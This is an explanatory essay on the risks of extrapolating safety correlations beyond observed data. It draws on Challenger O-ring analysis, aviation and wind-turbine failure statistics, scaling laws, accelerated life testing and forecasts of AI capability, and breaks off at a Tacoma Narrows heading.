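# Extrapolating safety correlations beyond the observed range

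## What it means to extrapolate a correlation

Extrapolation means predicting an outcome at values of a variable outside the range of the data. Safety forecasts depend on it whenever they concern something bigger, colder, faster or more capable than anything on record. For example, a forecaster might notice that larger machines tend to be more reliable, or that smarter AI models seem safer, and extend the pattern to a machine or model that nobody has built yet. Even if the pattern is real, the forecast can be wrong, either because the pattern doesn't have the cause the forecaster assumes or because it changes outside the measured range. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other.

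### Correlation, line and range

Two quantities correlate when they vary together. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely they follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, through 0 to +1, when they lie exactly on a rising one. Suppose a haulage firm tests its lorries' brakes at loads between 5 and 20 tonnes. If stopping distance rises with load and the points lie nearly on a line, r is close to +1. The regression line is the straight line that best fits the points, usually the one that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The firm might estimate from its slope that each extra tonne adds a metre to the stopping distance.

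The range of the data is the span of values, and of combinations of values, that somebody has observed. This firm's tests run from 5 to 20 tonnes, so predicting the stopping distance of a 12-tonne lorry is interpolation, and predicting that of a 40-tonne lorry is extrapolation. If the firm tested heavy loads only on dry roads and light loads only on wet ones, then a heavy lorry on a wet road is also outside the range, even though the records include many heavy lorries and many wet roads.

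A mechanism is the causal process by which one quantity affects another. Brakes turn motion into heat, a heavier lorry produces more heat, and brakes that get hot enough lose their grip. The tests between 5 and 20 tonnes might never have revealed this, but an engineer who knows it has a reason to distrust the metre-per-tonne rule at 40 tonnes.

### What can produce the pattern

A confounder is a third factor that influences both quantities and so produces or distorts their correlation. For example, rich airlines can afford both newer aircraft and better-trained crews, so newer aircraft would have fewer recorded accidents even if an aircraft's age had no effect on safety. A mediator is a factor through which one quantity affects the other. Larger pressure vessels, for instance, get more inspection, which prevents failures, so greater size lowers the failure rate through inspection.

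A selection effect is a pattern that arises because some cases never enter the data. A well-known example comes from the night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the booster rockets, discussed whether cold weather would harm the O-rings, the seals in the boosters' joints. They compared earlier flights by temperature, but included only flights with heat-damaged O-rings, and the damage showed no trend between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later added the undamaged flights, which revealed the correlation that leaving them out had hidden. O-rings were damaged on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

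Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated factors. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a methods paper, gives the example of two risk factors that are unrelated in the general population but negatively associated among hospital patients. Roughly, a patient who lacks one risk factor probably ended up in hospital because of the other. The same can happen in a file that contains only crashes. If either bad weather or a mechanical fault can bring an aircraft down, the crashes in good weather will mostly involve faults, and a careless reader might conclude that good weather causes mechanical faults.

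### Observing a value and setting it

The lecture notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Causal Inference* include a story about a mother who notices that tall children read better than short ones. She stretches her small child on a device until he is tall, and is dismayed to find that his reading has not improved. Height predicted reading ability without affecting it, presumably because older children are both taller and better readers.

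P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability that Y would have if somebody set X to x in every case. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that the first kind of quantity does not determine the second, because data on how things vary under one set of conditions do not show how they would vary under another. Working that out requires an assumption about which relationships stay the same when conditions change.

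An insurer can set next year's premium for a fleet using only P(Y | X) if nobody intends to alter the fleet. When developers plan to make a system larger or more capable, forecasting the result requires P(Y | do(X)), because it means estimating the effect of that change.

Some invented numbers show how much can hang on this. Suppose three AI systems have capability levels x = 1, 2 and 3, and that one use in ten of the first ends in an accident, one in a hundred of the second and one in a thousand of the third. On a logarithmic scale, where each step down is a tenfold drop, the accident rates are −1, −2 and −3. Suppose also that the developers gave the three systems amounts of safety testing z = 1, 2 and 3, and that the true law is

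log₁₀(accident rate) = x − 2z.

Capability makes accidents more likely, and testing makes them less likely by twice as much. Since testing (z) equals capability (x) in every observed case, the observed log accident rate is exactly −x, and its correlation with capability is r = −1. Anyone looking at capability alone would conclude that it makes systems safer.

Suppose a developer builds a system at level 4. If testing rose with capability only because well-funded developers bought more of both, funding was a confounder, and a developer who raises capability to 4 while leaving testing at 3 gets 4 − 6 = −2. That is one accident in a hundred, ten times the rate at level 3. If testing rose instead because a regulator demands more of it for more capable systems, testing was a mediator. Then z rises to 4 along with x, and the rate falls to one in ten thousand, as extrapolating the correlation would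 predict, for as long as the regulator keeps demanding the extra testing. Both explanations fit the same three data points. Pearl points out that a mediator satisfies the usual statistical definition of a confounder, so no calculation on the observed data can distinguish the two, and the analyst needs causal knowledge from another source.

An experiment that assigns the values of X at random removes confounding, so the association equals the average causal effect, as the Carnegie Mellon notes prove. But an experiment that assigns capability levels between 1 and 3 establishes the effect only in that range, so any claim about level 13 is still an extrapolation.

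### The prediction interval

Statisticians do have a formula for the uncertainty of a prediction from a regression line, and it does grow with distance. The variance of the prediction at a value x is

s²[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx],

where s² is the estimated variance of the points around the line, n is the number of points, x̄ is the mean of the observed x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that mean. The 1 stands for the scatter of individual outcomes, which would remain even if the analyst knew the line perfectly. The 1/n is there because the data fix the line's height only approximately. The last term comes from the slope: a small error in the slope does little damage near the middle of the data and a great deal far away. To get a 95 per cent prediction interval, one takes the square root of the variance, multiplies it by a number t that depends on the sample size,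 and goes that far above and below the line.

For observations at x = 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and Sxx is 2. The bracket is 1.33 at x = 2, 1.83 at x = 3 and 61.83 at x = 13, so the interval at x = 13 is nearly seven times as wide as at x = 2. However, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page of course material, lists conditions for using the formula, including that the true relationship is linear and that x lies within the scope of the model. The formula therefore measures uncertainty about which straight line is right, but not about whether a straight line is right at all.

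### Two curves through the same data

If we ignore testing, the log accident rate of the same three systems might follow the line −x or the curve −x + 0.1(x − 1)(x − 3). The two laws agree at levels 1 and 3, and between those levels they differ most at level 2, where the curve is 0.1 lower. In a thousand trial uses at level 2, the line predicts ten accidents and the curve about eight, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

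| Capability level | Accident rate on the line | Accident rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 126 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| 13 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 |

The curve keeps falling beyond the observed data until level 7, then rises. At level 13, the accident rate on the curve is back to its level 1 value, while the rate on the line is one in ten trillion.

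The prediction interval gives no warning of this. Suppose the curve is the true law and the measurements lie exactly on it, at −1, −2.1 and −3. Their correlation coefficient is −0.998. The regression line has a slope of −1, s is about 0.08, and at level 13 the line predicts a log accident rate of about −13, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −21.2 to −4.9. The true value is −1, so even the upper end of an interval spanning sixteen orders of magnitude understates the accident rate by a factor of more than 7,000. More data of the same kind would not help. The interval is wide largely because t is very large (12.7) with only three points, and extra measurements spread evenly between levels 1 and 3 would narrow it around the wrong value.

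### Distance and the choice of model

It would be fair to complain that the curve was chosen to make trouble. The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove that the trouble is general. They define model dependence at a point x as the gap between the predictions of two models that fit about equally well in the middle of the data, at x*. Call the models g₁ and g₂, and suppose that neither is ever steeper than some finite slope, L₁ for the first and L₂ for the second. Then

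|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂)|x − x*| + |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)|.

The proof bounds the gap between the two models' predictions at x by adding the change in the first model's prediction between x and x*, the gap between the models at x*, and the change in the second model's prediction between x* and x. Each change is at most that model's steepest slope times the distance, and the gap at x* is small because both models fit there. In the example, the steepest slopes are 1 and 1.2, the distance from 2 to 13 is 11, and the gap at x* is 0.1, so the bound is 11 + 13.2 + 0.1 = 24.3. The actual gap is 12. Two models may agree far from x*, but the bound grows linearly with distance, and the data do not keep the gap below it.

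King and Zeng give an everyday example. If a linear model predicts that one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income, it also predicts that fifty more years add $50,000. Nobody would believe the second figure, yet the arithmetic is the same. Somewhere between one year and fifty, the prediction comes to rest on the assumption of a straight line rather than on evidence. They argue that looking for a better-fitting model doesn't help, because there are no observations in that range to fit. The remedies they allow are better data, better theory or a different question.

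In *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, King and Zeng (2007) use foreign aid to explain why interpolation is safer than extrapolation. If we know how much aid countries receive after one natural disaster and after three, a smooth curve through those two points cannot stray far from them at two disasters, because it has to return to meet the point at three. It can stray further at four disasters, because no later point constrains it.

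With several variables, it is hard to see whether a question requires interpolation or extrapolation. King and Zeng use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every observation. For two variables, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around nails on a board. Predicting for a point outside the hull is extrapolation. In the testing example, the hull is just the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3), so a system with capability 3 and testing 2 falls outside it, although both values appear in the records. King and Zeng applied this check to a standard political question, what would happen if autocracies became full democracies and the reverse, and found that only 28.4 per cent of 5,814 cases (each one country in one year) fell inside the hull. For the other cases, the historical data contained no country similar enough to compare.

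Forecasts of AI progress have the same weakness. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on half its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes and reproduces the exponential rise since then. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. If both curves are extended to the start of 2029, METR's rises faster and faster, while the sigmoid flattens in the near future. The sigmoid fits the observed period with less error, but it has more parameters, and the paper says the comparison is not rigorous. New models will show which curve is more accurate as they come out, but there will be no comparable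 evidence about what happens at capability level 13 until somebody builds a system at that level.

One objection to this caution is that an analyst who knows the true form of the relationship can extrapolate a long way. Sambanis and Michaelides proposed measures of model dependence that use assumptions about that form. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) grant that their own data-based measures may be too conservative if the assumptions are correct. But they add that researchers are seldom certain of such assumptions and that observational data cannot test them. That seems right, and it leaves the question of how an analyst would know the form, which is usually by understanding the mechanism.

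The forecast for Challenger's launch was 31°F, whereas earlier flights had launched at between 53°F and 81°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call this an enormous extrapolation. They consider standard regression models inherently deficient for it, so their own model includes engineers' judgement. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the pre-launch teleconference by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. According to that account, Morton Thiokol told NASA by telefax that colder O-rings would be harder and that harder O-rings take longer to seat. This mechanism indicated the direction of the effect at 31°F, but not the probability of a disaster. The company called the temperature data "not conclusive" in the same telefax, and it recommended launching on schedule.

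## Size and reliability in engineering

Engineers regularly have to predict how a machine will behave at a size nobody has built. The record of smaller machines is the obvious place to start, but the relationship between size and reliability differs between fields. Large airliners have far fewer fatal accidents per hour than small private aircraft, whereas large wind turbines break down more often than small ones. In both fields, larger machines are physically harder to keep intact. Whether the statistics show this depends on how much work people put into preventing failures and what they count as a failure.

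### Airliners and private aircraft

American statistics separate the airlines from general aviation, which the National Transportation Safety Board's *Statistical Reviews* define as all civil flying except airline services and commuter and on-demand flights. Most general aviation takes place in small propeller aircraft. According to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, general aviation had 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, with 300 deaths on board. Major scheduled airlines had a fatal accident rate of 0.0 and no deaths on board.

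General aviation has enough accidents for a fairly steady estimate. In the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025), the fatal accident rate stays between 0.68 and 0.95 in every fiscal year from 2017 to 2024. The airlines' zero is harder to interpret because their fatal accidents are so rare that a year can pass without one. A chart of NTSB data on Voronoi, a data-graphics site, shows no fatal accidents on major airlines in nine of the thirteen years from 2011 to 2023. The other four years had some, so the true rate is very low but above zero.

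These categories describe kinds of flying, though, not sizes of aircraft. An airline captain and a private Cessna owner differ in their training, the rules they follow, who maintains their aircraft, and whether anyone will stop them from taking off in fog. According to AVweb's *AOPA’s Annual Safety Report Shows Rise In Accidents, Decline In Fatalities*, about 70 per cent of general aviation accidents in 2022 were pilot-related, and the overall accident rate was 4.30 per 100,000 hours. If better training had prevented every pilot-related accident, the rate would have fallen to about 1.3 with no change in aircraft size.

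The history of general aviation supports the same suspicion. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. General Aviation Safety Data* lists 4,793 accidents in 13.1 million flight hours in 1960, or 36.5 per 100,000 hours, and 1,908 in 27.1 million hours in 1999, or 7.0 per 100,000. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *McSpadden Report* gives a rate of 3.86 for 2023. Flight hours are estimates, so the comparison is rough, but the rate fell to about a tenth of its 1960 value while the typical light aircraft stayed much the same size. Differences in equipment, training and rules might therefore explain the airlines' record, and anyone who attributes it to aircraft size has to rule them out.

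### Wind turbines

Wind turbines allow a better comparison because turbines of very different sizes do the same job. For the doctoral thesis *The Reliability of Wind Turbines* (2008), Spinato analysed three surveys from 1993 to 2004.

| Survey | Number of turbines | Failures per turbine per year |
|---|---|---|
| WindStats, Germany | 1,291 to 4,285 | 1.44 |
| LWK, Schleswig-Holstein (Germany) | 158 to 643 | 1.75 |
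| WindStats, Denmark | 851 to 2,345 | 0.73 |

The Danish turbines were smaller and failed about half as often, but they were also older designs whose early faults had mostly been corrected. To avoid differences between countries, Spinato compared turbine models within the LWK survey in three size groups of around 300 kW, around 500 kW, and about a megawatt or more. Failures were more frequent in each larger group. He suggested three explanations: large turbines used newer technology, they were more complex, and their parts bore more stress relative to their strength. Only the last is a direct effect of size, and the data could not separate it from the other two. Evidence on the largest turbines was also limited, since the survey averaged only 8 to 14 turbines of each megawatt-class model, none with records from before 1998.

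Spinato, Tavner and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability of wind turbine subassemblies*, studied more than 6,000 turbines over 11 years. They found that generators and power converters were less reliable than those in other industries but improved with time. A large turbine's poor early record may therefore have been partly due to the newness of its technology.

More recent data include much larger machines. Walgern, Stratmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and O&M key performance indicators of onshore and offshore wind turbines*, collected maintenance reports on 1,089 turbines in seven European countries, with capacities up to 9 MW. Onshore turbines averaged 3.3 failures a year and offshore turbines 4.3. Per megawatt of capacity, onshore turbines failed more often, 1.729 times a year compared with 1.088 offshore, because the offshore turbines were larger. Dividing failures per turbine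 by failures per megawatt gives an average capacity of about 1.9 MW onshore and 4 MW offshore.

Walgern, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Data-Based Wind Turbine Reliability Modelling*, used the same dataset to estimate the effect of size separately from the effects of location and build year. For a turbine of a given age, their fitted relationship is

failure rate ∝ P^0.592 × 0.986^Y × 1.166^L,

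where P is the rated power, Y is the year the turbine entered service, and L is 1 onshore and 0 offshore. Doubling the power multiplies failures by 2^0.592, or 1.51. Dividing by P gives the rate per megawatt, which is proportional to P^−0.408 and so falls by about a quarter with each doubling. An operator who replaced fifty 2 MW turbines with twenty-five 4 MW ones could expect more failures per turbine but about 25 per cent fewer in total.

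The formula also accounts for most of the gap between the two locations. Increasing capacity from 1.9 to 4 MW should multiply failures by about 1.54, and moving offshore should divide them by 1.166, for a net factor of about 1.3. The actual ratio, 4.3 to 3.3, is also 1.3. This shows that the higher failure rate per offshore turbine has more to do with turbine size than with location, though the match isn't independent confirmation because both ratios come from the same turbines.

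Build year is a confounder because manufacturers have made turbines both larger and more reliable over time. If typical power doubled over ten years, the size effect would multiply failures by 1.51 and ten years of improvement would multiply them by 0.87 (0.986^10), so an analyst who ignored build year would see failures rise by a factor of only 1.31. The correlation between power and build year in the dataset is 0.788. In an ordinary regression with two explanatory variables, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²), which is 2.6 for this dataset. At r = 1 the expression becomes infinite, and no amount of such data would separate the two effects. Walgern and colleagues could separate them because some old turbines were large for their time and some new ones were small.

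The effect of size also varies widely between a turbine's systems, which the single exponent does not show. When rated power doubles, failures multiply by 2.68 in the power generation system, 1.94 in the rotor and 1.34 in the power converter, while the system that turns the turbine to face the wind shows no effect of size. For the drive train, an exponential curve fits best, with each extra megawatt multiplying failures by 1.353. On that curve, a 9 MW turbine, the largest size covered by the data, has about 11 times as many failures as a 1 MW turbine, and a 15 MW turbine has about 70 times as many. The 9 MW figure reflects the poor record of drive trains in the dataset's larger turbines, but the 15 MW figure depends on the curve keeping the same shape beyond the data.

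Planners make this kind of projection. Walgern and colleagues convert their offshore average into 10.9 failures a year for a 10 MW turbine, noting that this assumes failures rise in proportion to power. Using the exponent of 0.592 instead gives about 7.5, and assuming that every turbine fails as often as the average one in the data gives 4.3. All three figures are based on the same records, which contain no 10 MW turbines.

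### What size does by itself

If an engineer multiplies every length in a structure by k, its weight grows with its volume, by a factor of k³, but the cross-sections that carry the weight grow only by a factor of k². The stress, or force per unit of area, therefore rises by a factor of k³/k² = k. A column ten times as tall and ten times as wide bears ten times the stress from its own weight. Engineers call this the square-cube law, and Galileo described the underlying problem in 1638.

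Some loads do not follow this rule. The wind's force on a turbine blade grows with the blade's area, k², and its leverage grows with the blade's length, so the bending load grows as k³. The blade's resistance to bending also grows as k³, so the stress from the wind stays the same. The bending load from the blade's own weight grows as k⁴, so the stress from weight grows in proportion to k. Since the power a rotor can capture is proportional to the area it sweeps, doubling the power requires k = 1.41 and raises the stress from weight by 41 per cent. Designers compensate by changing the blade's shape and materials, but these changes may create other problems. Holding rated power constant, Walgern and colleagues found almost 10 per cent more rotor failures for each later year of commissioning, and suggested that slimmer, more flexible blades might be responsible.

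Larger objects can also be weaker for their size. In 1939 the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull worked out the statistics of materials that break at their worst flaw, as a chain breaks at its weakest link. Imagine a block of brittle material as a large number of small pieces, all of which must hold. The chance that the block survives is the product of the pieces' chances, so doubling the volume squares it. Weibull's formula for the chance that a volume V survives a stress σ is

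exp[−(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)^m],

where V₀ and σ₀ are reference values and m measures how uniform the material is. Two blocks have the same chance of survival when V₁σ₁^m = V₂σ₂^m, so their strengths are in the ratio

σ₂/σ₁ = (V₁/V₂)^(1/m).

With a Weibull modulus of m = 10, a plausible value for a ceramic, a block with a thousand times the volume has (1/1000)^(1/10), or about half, of the original's strength. With m = 50, it keeps 87 per cent. The formula doesn't apply to a structure that can shift load away from a cracked part, such as a rope with many strands.

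The two effects compound. If an engineer enlarges a ceramic part tenfold in every direction, its volume rises a thousandfold, the stress from its own weight rises tenfold, and its strength halves. A part that could originally bear twenty times the stress from its own weight would now be about to break.

Large machines also tend to have more parts. If a machine needs all n of its parts and each has an independent probability p of failing in a year, the probability of at least one failure that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, this probability is 9.5 per cent for a hundred parts and 63 per cent for a thousand.

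### The care that large machines receive

A large machine such as an airliner costs more to replace than a small one such as a Cessna and does more harm when it fails, so its owner has more reason to spend money on preventing failures. The money goes into design effort, inspection and redundancy (more parts than the machine strictly needs). The higher stakes and the precautions they motivate are therefore mediators between size and reliability.

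Redundancy also helps to explain why the aircraft and turbine data seem to conflict. Suppose an engine has a one in 100,000 chance of stopping on a flight. A twin-engined aircraft is about twice as likely as a single-engined one to have an engine stop, but if the engines fail independently, it loses all power only once in ten billion flights, which is 100,000 times less often. Fuel exhaustion can stop both engines at once, so the real advantage is smaller. The aviation statistics cover accidents, whereas Walgern and colleagues count any fault that requires a replacement part, and the average replacement visit takes 2.7 hours. If the aviation statistics covered replaced parts per aircraft, airliners might well rank behind Cessnas too.

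Even within one industry, the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Walgern and colleagues estimate that a 3 MW offshore turbine has 3.3 failures a year by their definition, but about 8.2 if they include repairs that need no new parts. That difference is larger than the effect of tripling the turbine's power.

Regulation and crew training are harder to classify because they can be either mediators or confounders. American rules require pilots to hold a specific qualification for any aircraft above 12,500 pounds, so size itself triggers the extra training, which makes training a mediator. But much of an airline's care comes from its business, which is a confounder because it produces both the care and the size. A company that sells scheduled flights to the public has to satisfy strict regulators and needs aircraft with many seats.

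The difference appears when someone changes only the size of a machine. If an airline replaces its aircraft with larger ones, its maintenance department and training programme remain in place and probably expand. A wealthy private owner who buys a retired airliner must by law use qualified pilots, but doesn't get the airline's dispatchers, simulators and spare crews with the aircraft. An estimate based on the correlation between size and safety would therefore overestimate how safe the owner's flights are, because the correlation reflects precautions that the owner isn't taking.

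Offshore location is another confounder. Developers put larger turbines at sea, and Walgern and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that developers also work harder to prevent failures there. That extra effort would make large turbines look more reliable than they would from size alone. A turbine's manufacturer matters about as much as its size. One offshore manufacturer's turbines failed 1.6 to 2.4 times as often per megawatt as those of its three competitors, according to Walgern and colleagues, while doubling a turbine's power multiplies its failures by only about 1.5.

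### Designs that never reach the data

Accident statistics cover only machines that stayed in service. Engineers abandon many large designs when calculations show they would fail, and regulators refuse to certify others. Some designs enter service but fail early and are withdrawn. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. After two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, the authorities grounded the type, and investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue. An analyst who compares only the aircraft flying today would count the airliners that replaced the Comet and leave out the Comet itself.

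Selection of this kind can reverse a correlation even if size makes every design more dangerous. Suppose half of all small aircraft designs would have one accident per million flight hours and the other half would have four. Doubling a design's size doubles its accident rate, so the large versions would have two and eight. A regulator allows every small design but rejects large designs with rates above three. The small aircraft in service then average 2.5 accidents per million hours and the large ones, all of the better design, average 2, so size appears to reduce the accident rate by a fifth.

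Someone who extends the trend through another doubling will predict 1.6 accidents. The two designs at that size would have four and sixteen, and the regulator would refuse both. If a developer flew the better design in a country without such a regulator, it would still have two and a half times as many accidents as predicted.

Dropout can also bias comparisons between small and large machines. Spinato notes that many of the older, smaller machines left the Danish turbine survey while new, larger ones entered it. If the unreliable ones left first, the small turbines that remained would look more reliable than small turbines in general. If owners instead scrapped the oldest, the bias would depend on how well those had been working.

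### A model of size and effort

A simple model combines these influences. Let S be a machine's size and E the effort that goes into keeping it safe, both equal to 1 for the smallest machine on record. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to S/E, so that size causes failures and effort prevents them, and suppose that effort has so far grown as S^1.5. The failure rate is then proportional to

S/S^1.5 = S^−0.5.

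At ten times the original size, effort is 31.6 times as great and the failure rate falls to 0.32 of its original value. When failure rate is plotted against size on logarithmic scales, all the observed machines lie exactly on a falling straight line. Extending that line to a hundred times the original size gives a failure rate of 0.1 of the original value.

Suppose that effort stops growing at size 10, perhaps because the company has hired every qualified engineer it can find or because the machine is too big for the largest test rig. At size 100 the failure rate is 100/31.6, or 3.2, which is about 32 times the forecast and higher than the rate for the smallest machine. The last column of the table shows a milder case in which effort keeps growing beyond size 10, but only as the square root of size.

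| Size | Forecast from the trend | Failure rate if effort stops growing at size 10 | Failure rate if effort grows more slowly after size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 32 | 3.2 |

The trend can reverse even if effort keeps growing. If effort grows as S^a, the failure rate is proportional to S^(1−a), which falls with size when a is greater than 1 and rises when a is less than 1. The same physics can therefore produce opposite correlations in two industries. In this model, the airlines' record suggests that effort has grown faster than size. The turbines' exponent of 0.592 corresponds to a = 0.41, which would mean that effort has grown more slowly than size. The model is far too crude to treat 0.41 as a measurement, but it shows that the sign of the correlation depends on how people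 respond to size, which can change even if the physics doesn't.

Records of effort wouldn't reveal the problem in advance, because effort rises with size up to size 10, just as testing rose with capability in the earlier example of three AI systems. Data on a few neglected large machines, or a few small ones that received unusual care, would help separate the effects of size and effort. An engineer who knew why the large machines had been failing less often could also provide this information.

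In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had argued that adopting best practices from other engineering fields would be enough to make AI safe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do more or less anything a capable human can.) Byrnes bases his analogy on the practices that make machines reliable, not on any tendency of larger machines to be safer. He writes that engineers of critical equipment know exactly what it should do and under what conditions, and have models that predict its performance from the properties of its components. They add redundancy, safety margins and inspections, and check the models against a wide range of tests. Byrnes agrees that AGI will need such practices, but he thinks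 nobody yet knows how to apply them to a system whose value lies in doing things its makers couldn't have specified.

One reply to Byrnes is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can find problems by trial and error. That would work in the size-and-effort model if the manufacturer had enough machines at size 20 to notice the problem and could survive the failures. Moving from size 10 to size 20, it would find nearly three times as many failures as the trend predicted, and could stop there. Byrnes's counterexample is a nuclear weapon that might ignite the atmosphere. He argues that testing it first at a tenth of its full yield and then at a fifth does not help, because success in the smaller tests does not show that the full explosion will be safe.

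## When a relationship holds outside its range and when it breaks

Some extrapolations are on much firmer ground than the one from a fifth of a bomb's yield to the whole. Chipmakers estimate ten-year lifetimes for products they have tested for six weeks, and few engineers think them reckless. A forecaster has good grounds for projecting a relationship beyond the data when four conditions hold:

- a known mechanism produces the relationship and still operates at the new value;
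- no new mechanism takes over on the way there;
- confounders and mediators keep moving with the variable as they did in the data;
- the same method, fitted only to the milder cases, correctly predicts the most extreme cases on record.

A forecaster can check the last condition with existing data by fitting the model without the extreme observations and testing how well it predicts them. The other conditions concern values nobody has observed, so the evidence for them has to come from physics, experiments on components or long experience with similar cases.

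### Accelerated life testing

*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. They run the components at high temperature, count the failures, and calculate how long the components would last at their normal operating temperature.

This works because heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that wear out electronics. Molecules need a minimum energy to react, called the activation energy, Ea, and more of them have it at higher temperatures. In the late 1800s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius found that the rate of a simple reaction is

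R = γ exp(−Ea/kT),

where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), k is Boltzmann's constant, and γ depends on the material. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in use cancels γ and leaves the acceleration factor,

exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Suppose a chip runs at 55°C (328.15 K) and the laboratory tests it at 125°C (398.15 K). The reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures differ by 0.000536. With energy in electronvolts (eV), 1/k is 11,605, so the factor is exp(6.22 × Ea). For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, that is about 78, so a thousand hours of testing represents almost nine years of use. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, uses the same temperatures and activation energy and lists a factor of 77.

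If the activation energy is 0.4 eV, the factor is only 12, and the same thousand hours represents about 16 months. Each 0.1 eV of error multiplies or divides the result by 1.9. Such uncertainty about the activation energy is common. For an adhesive-bonded power component designed to run at 50°C, Escobar and Meeker report that experience suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. Testing it at 120°C could therefore speed up its ageing by 12.9 to 46.4 times.

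The choice between formulas matters less. Henry Eyring's later theory multiplies the Arrhenius rate by a power of the temperature. For a device that runs at 90°C, is tested at 160°C and has an activation energy of 1.2 eV, the Arrhenius factor is 491 and one version of Eyring's is 586, which is 19 per cent higher. The gap is smaller in practice because engineers who estimate the activation energy from data get a different value under each formula, which largely offsets the difference. In the earlier example of three AI systems, two curves that fitted about equally well differed by twelve orders of magnitude when extrapolated. Here, the theory of chemical reactions rules out almost every curve that could produce such a large difference.

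A second reaction is still possible, though. Suppose a chip can fail through process A, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, or through process B, with 0.4 eV. At 125°C, process A causes 90% of failures. The engineers correctly identify process A and apply its activation energy to all the failures. The table gives failures per million hours of operation.

| Temperature | Process A | Process B | Actual total | Engineers' forecast |
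|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125°C | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 55°C | 11.6 | 8.3 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| 25°C | 0.96 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Cooling slows process A much more than process B, so process B, a minor cause of failure in the oven, becomes the main one at room temperature, where the chips fail nearly three times as often as forecast. Another test at 150°C would hardly help. The failure rates at 125°C and 150°C together imply an activation energy of 0.68 eV, close enough to 0.7 that most engineers would take it as confirmation. To detect the problem, they would have to examine the failed chips and measure each process separately. Escobar and Meeker similarly recommend an adequate model of each important step.

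Extrapolation can also overstate risk. Escobar and Meeker describe a manufacturer that spent heavily to remove a failure that occurred only under the extreme stress of the test and would never have happened in use.

Since the laboratory sets the temperature, no confounder links temperature to failure, but a mediator such as humidity can still make the test misleading. Humidity makes circuit boards fail sooner, and hot air can hold far more water than cold air. If an engineer heats a sealed chamber from 25°C to 85°C without adding water, the relative humidity falls from, say, 60 per cent to about 3 per cent. Corrosion that would destroy the board in a damp office might then barely appear in the test, so laboratories studying corrosion have to control humidity too.

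Tests that speed up use instead of heating the product have a similar weakness. A washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week should reach that point in about 10 months at 112 loads a week, if the number of loads it can survive doesn't depend on how often the machine runs. A toaster tested this way needs time to cool between slices, or the accumulated heat will change how it fails. Some photocopier components last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overestimate their lives.

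Checking a forecast against actual use is often slow. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic device that had to meet a target for failures over 30,000 hours at 10°C. In tests, 14 of 15 units failed at 80°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C, 10 of 100 at 40°C and none of 30 at 10°C. The result at 10°C matches the fitted curve but is weak evidence for it, because all 30 units would survive about 4 per cent of the time even if each had a one-in-ten chance of failing during the test. A better check would be to fit the curve to the two hottest groups and predict the failures at 40°C, where ten units did fail.

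Escobar and Meeker acknowledge that the Arrhenius formula is a strong assumption for most products and that engineers usually can't verify it completely, but they report that it has worked satisfactorily in many applications. They quote another specialist who says that, for motor insulation, data that don't fit the formula are more suspect than the formula itself. That confidence comes from long experience with one material and one way of failing, and the designer of a new kind of machine doesn't have such experience.

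### Tacoma Narrows

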